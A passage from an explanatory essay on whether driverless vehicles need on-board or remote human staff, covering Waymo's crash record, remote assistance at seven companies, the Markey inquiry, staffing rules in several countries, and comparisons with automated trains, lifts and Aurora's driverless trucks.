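Pilots can even account for a high percentage of accidents because flying has become safer. For example, mechanical failures might cause 80 accidents a year and pilots 20. If engineers then cut the mechanical ones to 4 and better training cuts the pilots' to 16, the pilots' share rises from 20% to 80%, although they cause fewer accidents than before. Albright (2015), who writes about flying, says that pilots' actual share of accidents rose while the number they caused fell.

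### Wisk's case for an air taxi without a pilot

Wisk argues that pilots have to control the aircraft, talk to controllers, avoid other traffic and monitor complex systems all at once. It writes that by removing pilot error, "we're inherently making a safer system". It also expects to lower operating costs and avoid problems from pilot shortages. A pilot in a small air taxi also takes up some of the limited space that a paying passenger could use.

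Elan Head, who wrote the Air Current article, thinks the safety case is weaker than this. Small aircraft crash more often than airliners, but their pilots also have much less support from procedures, air traffic control and company management. In January 2020 a helicopter pilot near Los Angeles flew into cloud, became disoriented and crashed, killing all nine people on board, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. An automated aircraft would presumably not have become disoriented. But helicopters there lacked practical routes for flying on instruments, and the pilot was under pressure to finish the trip. Automated air taxis would need better routes and procedures, which would also make flights with pilots safer.

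That objection seems right. Wisk's argument compares its future aircraft with today's accidents, but a fair test would compare both kinds of aircraft in the improved system. The argument also leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. The case is weaker still for airliners, which already have an excellent record with two pilots. Boeing's Mike Sinnett said in 2017 that carmakers had to do better than 40,000 road deaths a year, while "we have to be as good as zero".

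Wisk also plans to keep people involved. Its policy manager told NBAA, a business aviation association, that one operator on the ground might supervise up to three aircraft. Painter (2025), testifying to Congress for Wisk, said that human oversight "remains critical". The company was still seeking certification at the time, so it had no record of passenger service with which to answer the criticism.

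### Waymo's crash record

Waymo does have such a record. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot work out their crash rates.

The main independent analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison group was all drivers in the same urban areas, who together drove about 222 billion miles. The study excludes freeways, because driverless Waymo cars did not use them then.

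Companies had to report even tiny bumps involving their automated cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. To make the crash rates comparable, the researchers read the companies' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. When they were unsure, they included the crash. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers.

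| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
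| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was therefore 68% lower, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%. There were too few pedestrian and cyclist crashes to show a difference. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

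Waymo's own researchers have published three peer-reviewed papers on the method behind the company's figures. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The company has since applied the same method to a much longer distance, the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The data now cover Atlanta as well as the four earlier cities. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average drivers would have had over that distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. This table breaks down the injury crashes, regardless of fault.

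| Type of injury crash | Expected from average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

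The 95% reduction in serious crashes means there were about three, where average drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, which is still very large.

The IIHS researchers and Waymo found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but they used different benchmarks for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most time, and it adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. These adjustments are reasonable, but they help explain why Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco when the IIHS figures imply about 76%. The size of the reduction depends a good deal on the benchmark, but injury crashes fall under either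 one.

The IIHS analysis is not entirely independent, because IIHS had to use the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. IIHS also noted that nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody on board, so there were fewer people to injure.

Both analyses compare Waymo with human drivers in general, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. Beating that average is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the cars beat a sober, attentive driver or a professional one. Waymo says no public data exist for a comparison with human taxi drivers.

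The data also cover a limited range of roads and weather. Both analyses leave out freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts worry that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Results from Phoenix are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter, or of how another company's cars would perform anywhere.

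Deaths are still too rare to support firm conclusions. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, about one would be expected over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but an average driver would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo's total of about three includes serious injuries as well as deaths, which suggests a lower death rate, though chance could still explain the gap.

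Comparing Waymo's cars with and without a safety monitor would be the most direct test of the case for removing the operator. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers thought worth reporting to the police, 25 happened under human supervision. Waymo doesn't publish the mileage for those trips, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. The record does show that a car with nobody at the wheel can do much better than the average driver, at least on these streets.

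Waymo's vehicles can ask remote assistants for help, and these assistants may have prevented some crashes. The crash figures therefore don't show how a fleet without human support would perform. They also leave out incidents in which a car blocks a street or breaks a traffic rule without hitting anything.

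## The case for moving the operator to a remote centre

Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, but the company keeps staff on duty day and night in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines to help with situations the software cannot reliably resolve. Supporters of this arrangement agree with the unions that automated vehicles still need people, but think those people can work from an office, where each can help dozens of vehicles.

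The transport writer Andrew Miller defends remote assistance in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026). He argues that the range of driving situations is effectively infinite, so a company that waited until its software could handle all of them would wait forever. Without remote help, a car that met an odd arrangement of traffic cones would have to freeze or guess. Taxi drivers already radio their dispatchers and truckers call their fleet managers, and nobody takes this as proof that they can't drive.

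Sharing staff between vehicles also deals with part of Bainbridge's problem. If each car needs help once every ten hours, a safety monitor on board would step in about once a shift and spend the rest of it watching. A remote agent serving 40 such cars would get four requests an hour, which is enough to stay in practice, and wouldn't have to watch anything in between.

The disadvantage is that the agent knows nothing about the scene when the request arrives. The plant operators Bainbridge described could come in early to get a feel for the process, but a remote agent has only seconds to understand the situation. Remote help therefore works best when the vehicle can slow down or stop while it waits.

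### A remote assistance session

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote staff work. All seven use remote assistance. Their replies and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describe the job in some detail.

A session starts when the vehicle's software sends a request. In Waymo's example, a car reaches roadworks with unusually placed cones, and the software requests help identifying which lane they close. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as the typical case for Aurora's driverless trucks. Some Waymo requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. Waymo's software may also send a request as a precaution when it could confidently carry on alone.

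Waymo's dispatch system then passes the request to an available agent whom the company has trained and certified for that kind of question. The agent has not been watching the car. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, stresses this in the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). He rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

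The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Zoox's agents can also hear the street and see what the car is about to do. Motional's agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the cabin.

Waymo's agents can influence the car's route to different degrees. They can answer a factual question, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a suggested path. At May Mobility and Motional, the software may propose a plan for the agent to approve. A Motional agent might instead suggest two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area where the car would otherwise wait.

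The software then checks the advice against what its sensors currently detect, and can follow it, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car does not take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, and the agent proposes a way back into the road. If the car still cannot continue, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive it away.

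The car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits for an agent to reply. Waymo told Markey that in the vast majority of cases the software finds an answer first. When an agent does reply, it takes "a matter of seconds" from request to answer, including the time the agent spends looking at the scene. The agent then returns to the pool to wait for the next request from any car.

Waymo leaves collisions, conversations with the police and towing to an Event Response Team of its most experienced agents, all based in the United States.

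Agents' work changes as the software improves. According to Motional's letter to Markey, about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and steering round things. Motional also uses paths that agents have reviewed as training data, so each session may reduce the need for later ones. Motional doesn't give the total number of sessions in the letter, so these percentages show a change in the mix of sessions but not how much less help the cars need.

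All of these companies say their software would refuse unsafe advice, but this check can fail. A Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

### Remote driving

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive cars remotely on public roads. In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew. The remote driver can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car's software then limits the speed to 10 miles per hour. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes that the car must be stationary when remote driving begins.

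Tesla's agents can first try other commands, which move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, lock or unlock its doors, or restart its systems.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a similar tool. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it reaches the shoulder. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

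Miller reports that two Chinese companies, Baidu and WeRide, also use people who can drive the cars remotely.

Remote driving depends much more on the speed of the data link than remote assistance does, because the video reaches the driver slightly late and the driver's commands reach the car slightly late. If each delay is 250 milliseconds, a car at 10 miles per hour travels about 2 metres before even an instant reaction can take effect, and a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 14.5 metres. Tesla's speed limit is therefore a sensible precaution, but it also means that remote driving, as Tesla uses it, cannot replace a driver on an ordinary trip.

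### The Markey investigation

The day after Markey sent his letters, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Markey called this "completely unacceptable". A Republican congressman, Buddy Carter, asked the Transportation Department to investigate, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

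This table combines the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) with the companies' letters. The delays are for data travelling one way and exclude the time an agent takes to think.

| Company | Where its agents work | Can agents drive the vehicle? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140; worst case 500 |
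| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 |

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in American road rules, but they don't need a US licence. Markey's staff consider this an unprecedented risk. Motional is the only other company with agents who lack a US licence, and those few have physical disabilities that prevent them from getting one.

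Markey's staff also criticise the delays, and cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies don't use remote driving, and the staff acknowledge that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. An agent in the Philippines gets the picture a tenth of a second later than one in Arizona, which matters little when the exchange takes several seconds. The street may have changed by the time any agent answers, so safety depends mainly on whether the software detects that the advice is out of date.

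The objection about licences seems stronger. An agent who misunderstands an American road sign or school bus rule can give bad advice even over a fast connection. A US licence would at least show that the agent had passed a test on such rules, though it wouldn't guarantee good advice.

The companies also manage their agents' fatigue differently. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and their requests go to someone else. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. In 2025 Waymo had the German certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance, and says the audit confirmed that its agents advise the cars and do not drive them.

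All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility argued that companies count sessions differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Regulators could solve that problem by setting a common definition, as they have for crash reports. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much of a company's safety record depends on its remote staff.

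### What the staffing figures show

Waymo disclosed that in February 2026 about 70 of its agents were on duty at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over 4 million miles a week.

With 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents, there are about 43 vehicles per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 agent-hours a week (70 × 168), so 4 million miles a week is about 340 miles per agent-hour.

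These figures show that people in the Philippines are not secretly driving the cars. If we assume, for illustration, that Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, they spend about 23 hours on the road for every hour an agent works. Even an agent who never paused could give each car less than three minutes of attention per hour of driving.

But neither ratio is enough to work out how often the cars get help, because that also depends on how long each request takes and how busy the agents are. If a request takes 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time, each agent handles 60 requests an hour, or one for every 6 miles driven. If a request takes two minutes and agents are busy a tenth of the time, each handles three an hour, or one for every 113 miles. Both cases fit Waymo's staffing, but the first involves twenty times as many requests.

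The averages also obscure differences in what the agents and vehicles are doing. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on a single crash, and some of the 3,000 vehicles are charging or parked at any moment. Even a count of requests would overstate how often the cars use human advice, because Waymo's software usually resolves the situation before an agent answers.

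Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave figures on remote assistance in November 2023, shortly after it had suspended its driverless service. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise told CNBC that a car had a remote assistance session every four to five miles and that the company employed roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 cars.

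If each car needed help 2% to 4% of the time, a fully occupied agent could have served 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had more staff than that, presumably so that cars would not have to wait for help. These figures describe Cruise's software, not Waymo's, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo's staffing in February 2026 doesn't rule out a request rate as high as Cruise's, at which each Waymo agent would have received a request about every 48 seconds.

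Waymo's ratio is also out of date. Herger put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026, which would be roughly 57 to 64 vehicles per agent if Waymo had hired nobody since February. Waymo wrote to Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, so staff numbers need not grow as fast as the distance driven. At February's ratio, the 20,000 cars Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty, compared with 20,000 operators if every car carried one.

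### Legal duties of remote staff

Several governments have created legal roles for the people or companies that look after driverless vehicles remotely, and the duties vary a good deal.

| Place | Post | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres, switch off the system if necessary, contact passengers after a stop | In force since July 2021 |
| Britain | Licensed operator | Detect and deal with problems during journeys that have no responsible driver on board | Act passed in May 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
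| Japan | Specified automated operation supervisor | Supervise from on board or a remote centre, and respond to accidents and police instructions | In force since April 2023 |
| China | Remote safety operator | Oversee driverless taxis, with no more than three for each operator | National guidelines issued in December 2023 |
| California | Remote assistant or remote driver | Advise or drive the vehicle, stop it when necessary, follow instructions from emergency crews | Rules adopted in April 2026 and phased in |

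Germany's technical supervisor does much the same job as a Waymo agent, but has personal legal duties. When the vehicle cannot continue within its normal rules, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification, far more than the American companies ask of their agents.

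Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the duty on a company instead. The company would need an operator's licence to run vehicles with no responsible driver on board, and would have to make sure somebody dealt with breakdowns and other problems. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the whole act in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

Japan lets the supervisor sit in the vehicle or at a remote centre. In its first approved driverless service, in the town of Eiheiji, one person supervised three small electric carts. China's national guidelines set a maximum of three driverless taxis per person and require the consent of the city government. Under a limit of three cars per person, Waymo would have needed 1,000 remote staff on duty for its 3,000 cars in February, about 14 times as many as it had.

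California's new rules set different requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. During testing, under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a remote driver needs a DMV permit, three years with a valid licence and a good driving record. A remote driver of a heavy truck must also obey truckers' limits on working hours. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and certification for each type of request. The DMV doesn't specify that an assistant's licence must be American.

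The testing rules don't set a fixed number of vehicles per assistant, but a company must explain to the DMV how it decides how many assistants to have available. It must also report its average and maximum delays and describe how it tested its vehicles' ability to cope with them. Assistants must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop, so their legal role goes a little further than giving advice.

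On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from police, fire and ambulance crews within 30 seconds (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Some of the rules applied at once, and the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

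California's legislature has since gone further with Senate Bill 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Companies face fines of up to $10,000 if their vehicles obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requirements for remote drivers and local support staff begin in 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

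The bill's supporters and opponents argued over staffing ratios and licences. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that would have required one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles and a California licence for both assistants and drivers. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese), the sponsor's summary, instead describes a requirement that remote drivers work in the United States and hold a US licence. A rule limited to remote drivers would not apply to Waymo's advisers in the Philippines.

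Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to a version of the bill that required one remote worker for every three vehicles, because the ratio ignored how often vehicles request help. The criticism is fair, because a fixed ratio would require the same staff for a car that needs help every 5 miles as for one that needs it every 500, and would give companies less reason to improve. A limit on how long vehicles may wait for an answer would address the problem more directly, but regulators could check compliance only if companies gave them the figures they refused to give Markey.

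A revised District of Columbia bill of 9 November 2026 would let the city's taxi regulator set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit the operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*.

### If nobody answers

The companies mainly respond to worries about delays, tired agents and lost connections by saying that the vehicle stays safe without any help. Interiano wrote that if an Aurora agent fails to respond for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox's cars can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and if one of Waymo's centres fails, the system sends the work to another.

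This differs importantly from a Level 3 car, whose design relies on a person responding within seconds. If a remote assistant falls asleep, the result should be a delay, not a crash. The arrangement also makes an attack on the data link less dangerous. An intruder could not take over the steering or brakes of Aurora's trucks, for example, because neither can be controlled remotely.

Markey's staff reply that the companies assume a vehicle can always get off the road without advice. A vehicle may ask for help because its way is blocked, and it may then have to stop in a traffic lane. Passengers and other drivers still need somebody to get it moving again.

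Shared staff are also least able to help when many vehicles need them at once. Seventy agents can support 3,000 cars because the cars normally need help at different times. But a power cut that disables traffic lights across a city, as in San Francisco in December 2025, can lead many cars to request help within minutes.

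## The case for attendants who do not drive

Transport unions and some disability advocates argue that somebody should stay on board after software takes over the driving, to do the many parts of a driver's job that have little to do with steering. These include shaking a sleeping passenger awake and lifting a wheelchair into the boot. A remote assistant can advise a car on how to get past a row of traffic cones, but can't do either of these tasks.

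Unlike the licensed monitors some lawmakers want, attendants have regular work and don't have to sit ready for a failure that almost never comes, a task Bainbridge thought people do badly. If an attendant is slow or distracted, the vehicle still drives safely. But companies have found other ways to get much of the attendants' work done.

| Task | What happens in a robotaxi or driverless truck | Who or what does it now |
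|---|---|---|
| Helping disabled and elderly riders | Riders bring a helper or book a car with a driver | Often nobody in the driverless service |
| Checking on sleeping or ill riders | Remote staff speak to them, then call 911 | Remote staff and emergency crews |
| Closing doors | Some vehicles close their own; otherwise the company pays someone nearby | Machines or gig workers |
| Evacuation | Riders open the doors and get out | Riders |
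| Preventing harassment | Remote staff can check cameras and call the police | Remote staff and police, from a distance |
| Securing cargo | Staff load and check the trailer before it leaves | Depot staff |
| Roadside inspection | Trained inspectors check the truck before departure | Depot staff |
| Warning traffic about a stopped truck | Lights on the cab flash | Machines |

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American truck inspectors, adopted the inspection arrangement in 2022. A driverless truck that passes a thorough check at its depot can signal this to officers along the route, who then normally let it go by. Cargo is harder to deal with in advance because loads shift. US rules require truck drivers to check their cargo again within the first 50 miles, although sealed trailers are exempt.

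### Passengers who need help

Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK.

Emergency crews in Austin call these cases "sleepers". They had 99 in Waymo's first nine months in the city, about one every three days. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, though San Francisco's own officials did not give reporters a figure.

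If the remote assistant can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local emergency medical service, said that only about 3% of these calls lead to a hospital trip. That would be about three of the 99, and a taxi driver could have woken most of the other passengers in seconds.

Cities now pay for some of this work, which taxi companies used to cover through drivers' wages. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the reporters that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. Ninety-nine calls is not many for a city of Austin's size, but each one can tie up a crew that someone else needs.

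Better sensors might solve part of the problem. Some carmakers already fit cabin radar that can detect the breathing of a child left in the back seat. A remote assistant could use the same equipment to check that a passenger is alive, but not to tell whether the passenger is drunk, asleep or seriously ill.

Other incidents are less common or less serious. At least two women have given birth in Waymo cars. Passengers also leave doors open, and the companies pay nearby gig workers to close them. Waymo charges riders $50 for cleaning if they report their own mess and $100 if the next passenger finds it. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that its cars can be safer than an ordinary taxi in an emergency, because a taxi driver may not know what to do. He may be right about births, but a driver or attendant needs no medical training to wake a passenger.

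Drivers also influence how passengers behave. In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, Neuman (2026) described two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a driverless taxi. Waymo disabled the car and alerted the police. A driver might have ended the ride sooner without needing a camera in the cabin.

A driver or attendant can be a danger too. Uber's safety reports record thousands of serious sexual assaults on its rides since 2017, with both drivers and riders among the accused. Passengers will differ on whether they feel safer alone or with a staff member on board.

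Disabled passengers also differ in what they need. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimated that 25.5 million Americans have a disability that makes travel difficult. A driverless car could be enough for the blind commuter in Urmson's talk, but someone who can't get from the front door to the kerb, or can't fasten wheelchair straps, still needs another person. US rules require staff on public buses to help with ramps and straps, and taxi drivers may not refuse to help stow a wheelchair. Waymo has dealt with this partly by offering wheelchair-accessible vehicles with human drivers through its app.

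### Trains with and without staff

Railways have used automation for much longer, and some lines have removed the driver but kept an attendant. An international standard for urban railways defines four grades of automation above driving purely by sight.

| Grade | Who drives | Staff on the train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver, with equipment that can stop the train if the driver passes a signal or goes too fast | Driver | Many main-line railways |
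| 2 | The train, between stations | A driver in the cab starts the train, watches the track and usually works the doors | Victoria line, London |
| 3 | The train | An attendant works the doors and can drive if the system fails | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| 4 | The train | None required | Paris Metro line 14, Copenhagen Metro |

The Docklands Light Railway opened in east London in 1987. Its attendants close the doors, check tickets, answer questions and walk through the train. If the automatic system fails, they unlock a control panel at the front and drive, usually slowly.

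Most DLR stations opened without staff or ticket barriers, so the attendant was often the only employee a passenger would meet. The platforms also have no screen doors to keep people off the track, so an attendant is useful for checking that the train's doors are clear before it leaves. But staff don't have to lift wheelchairs aboard, because the platforms are nearly level with the train floors.

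Lille's metro, which opened in 1983, has no staff on its trains. Glass screens separate the platform from the track and open only when a train has stopped. Nuremberg instead uses sensors that detect people on the track. In 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, with just over 1,000 kilometres of track.

Many of these metros still employ people to look after passengers. Copenhagen's stewards move between trains and stations, check tickets and help travellers. They can also drive a train that breaks down. One steward can cover several trains, while the DLR needs an attendant on every train. When DLR staff went on strike for two days in November 2015, its driverless trains stopped running.

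The best staffing figures come from a 2015 paper in *Transportation Research Record*, in which Cohen, Barron and colleagues compared metro lines. They found that lines without on-board staff could run with 30% to 70% fewer employees, although higher pay for the remaining staff could reduce the saving. These lines also needed more expensive trains and equipment.

The safety record doesn't clearly favour trains with attendants or trains without staff. In 1993 an unstaffed train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire caused an unstaffed train to set off backwards and hit the buffers about 25 metres away. An attendant would have had only a few seconds to notice and stop it. On the DLR, which has attendants, two trains collided in 1991 while one was running automatically and a member of staff was driving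 the other. Serious accidents are rare on both kinds of line, and the lines differ in too many other ways for these cases to show how much difference an attendant makes.

Attendants are more clearly useful after a train has stopped. In July 2014 two failures within five days halted Vancouver's SkyTrain, which does not assign staff to individual trains. Some passengers, tired of waiting, forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. An attendant could have explained the delay and led people out safely, or perhaps driven the train to the next station. The transport authority's independent review recommended getting staff to stranded trains faster, which would be cheaper than putting someone on every train.

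The DLR is good evidence that attendants can be useful for decades after a train stops needing a driver. The other metros show that a railway can manage without an attendant on each train if it pays for well-designed platforms and has staff nearby, but a taxi company does not have that kind of control over the kerb where its passengers get in.

### Lift operators

Supporters of driverless cars often compare them to lifts. National Public Radio told the popular version of this story in 2015, drawing on the lift historian Lee Gray. Lifts that needed no operator existed by 1900, but passengers were afraid of them. A 1945 strike in New York then persuaded building owners to get rid of operators, and the industry won passengers over with recorded voices, emergency telephones and big red stop buttons.

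The dates are roughly right, but the push-button lifts of 1900 could not serve a busy office tower. Otis, the largest American lift maker, sold them in the 1890s, mainly for private houses and small blocks of flats. A typical one could not respond to another call until it had finished the first, which would have been unworkable with hundreds of people arriving at nine o'clock.

A busy building needed lifts that could store many calls, stop level with the floor and close their doors without crushing anyone. Several lifts also had to share the calls between them. Engineers solved these problems over the next half-century. By the mid-1920s Otis had a system that chose the stops and slowed the lift automatically, while an operator pressed the floor buttons and worked the doors, a job much like the driver's on a Grade 2 train. In 1950 Otis installed lifts in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas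 that could serve a large office building without operators.

Most lift operators in large buildings lost their jobs during the 1950s and 1960s, much less than 50 years after the technology became workable. Passengers' nervousness was therefore not the only reason operators had lasted so long. In 1945, a strike by about 15,000 lift operators, doormen and other building workers gave owners a strong reason to buy the new systems. But the technology was becoming good enough at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

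The economist James Bessen found in 2016 that, of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator was the only one that had disappeared mainly because of automation. Signs and receptionists took over the operators' task of giving directions, guards in the lobby took over watching who came in, and trapped passengers used an alarm or telephone to call for help.

New York's transit authority kept attendants in the large lifts at several deep subway stations in northern Manhattan long after the lifts could run automatically. Passengers depend on these lifts to reach the platforms, and they said they felt safer with someone there. When the authority planned to remove the attendants in 2018, passengers and local politicians objected, and it dropped the plan. The lifts carry crowds of strangers deep underground, so one attendant can reassure many people.

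### Aurora's driverless trucks

Freight should be the easiest case for removing everyone from the vehicle, because there are no passengers who might fall asleep or need directions. Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the start of May 2025, but within about two weeks a person was back in the driver's seat.

PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this because they contained some prototype parts. Urmson wrote that Aurora didn't think the person was necessary but would respect the request. Aurora called this person an "observer" and said its software would still do all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong. Observers had already been riding in the back on some trips.

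The observer was not there to care for cargo or to make up for a known weakness in the software, but having one was still expensive. A truck with an observer has to stop or change observers at the end of a shift, which removes much of the advantage of software that can drive around the clock.

Meanwhile, Aurora was in a dispute over roadside warning devices, which a truck with nobody on board can't put out. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, US rules give the driver ten minutes to put out the devices, usually three reflective triangles. If the truck is just beyond a bend or the top of a hill, the driver has to carry one back between 100 and 500 feet to give approaching traffic an earlier warning.

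Waymo, which was then also working on trucks, joined Aurora in asking to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, refused in December 2024. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes the two studies the companies submitted. In one, 48 people drove past stopped trucks on a test track in Virginia and said they preferred the lights to triangles. In the other, Aurora recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted to a truck on the shoulder of a Texas interstate, and similar proportions reacted to the lights and to the triangles.

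FMCSA thought this was too little evidence for a nationwide exemption covering every company with driverless trucks. Neither study reported the weather. The application was also vague about the lights, since it would have allowed "any configuration of similar effectiveness". But the agency remained open to a narrower request.

Aurora sued in January 2025, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. That October, FMCSA gave it a three-month waiver, with renewal expected if nothing went wrong (*Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2025). Truck Drivers US reported that Aurora then said it would drop the lawsuit. A later waiver ran from April to July 2026, according to an FMCSA letter (2026).

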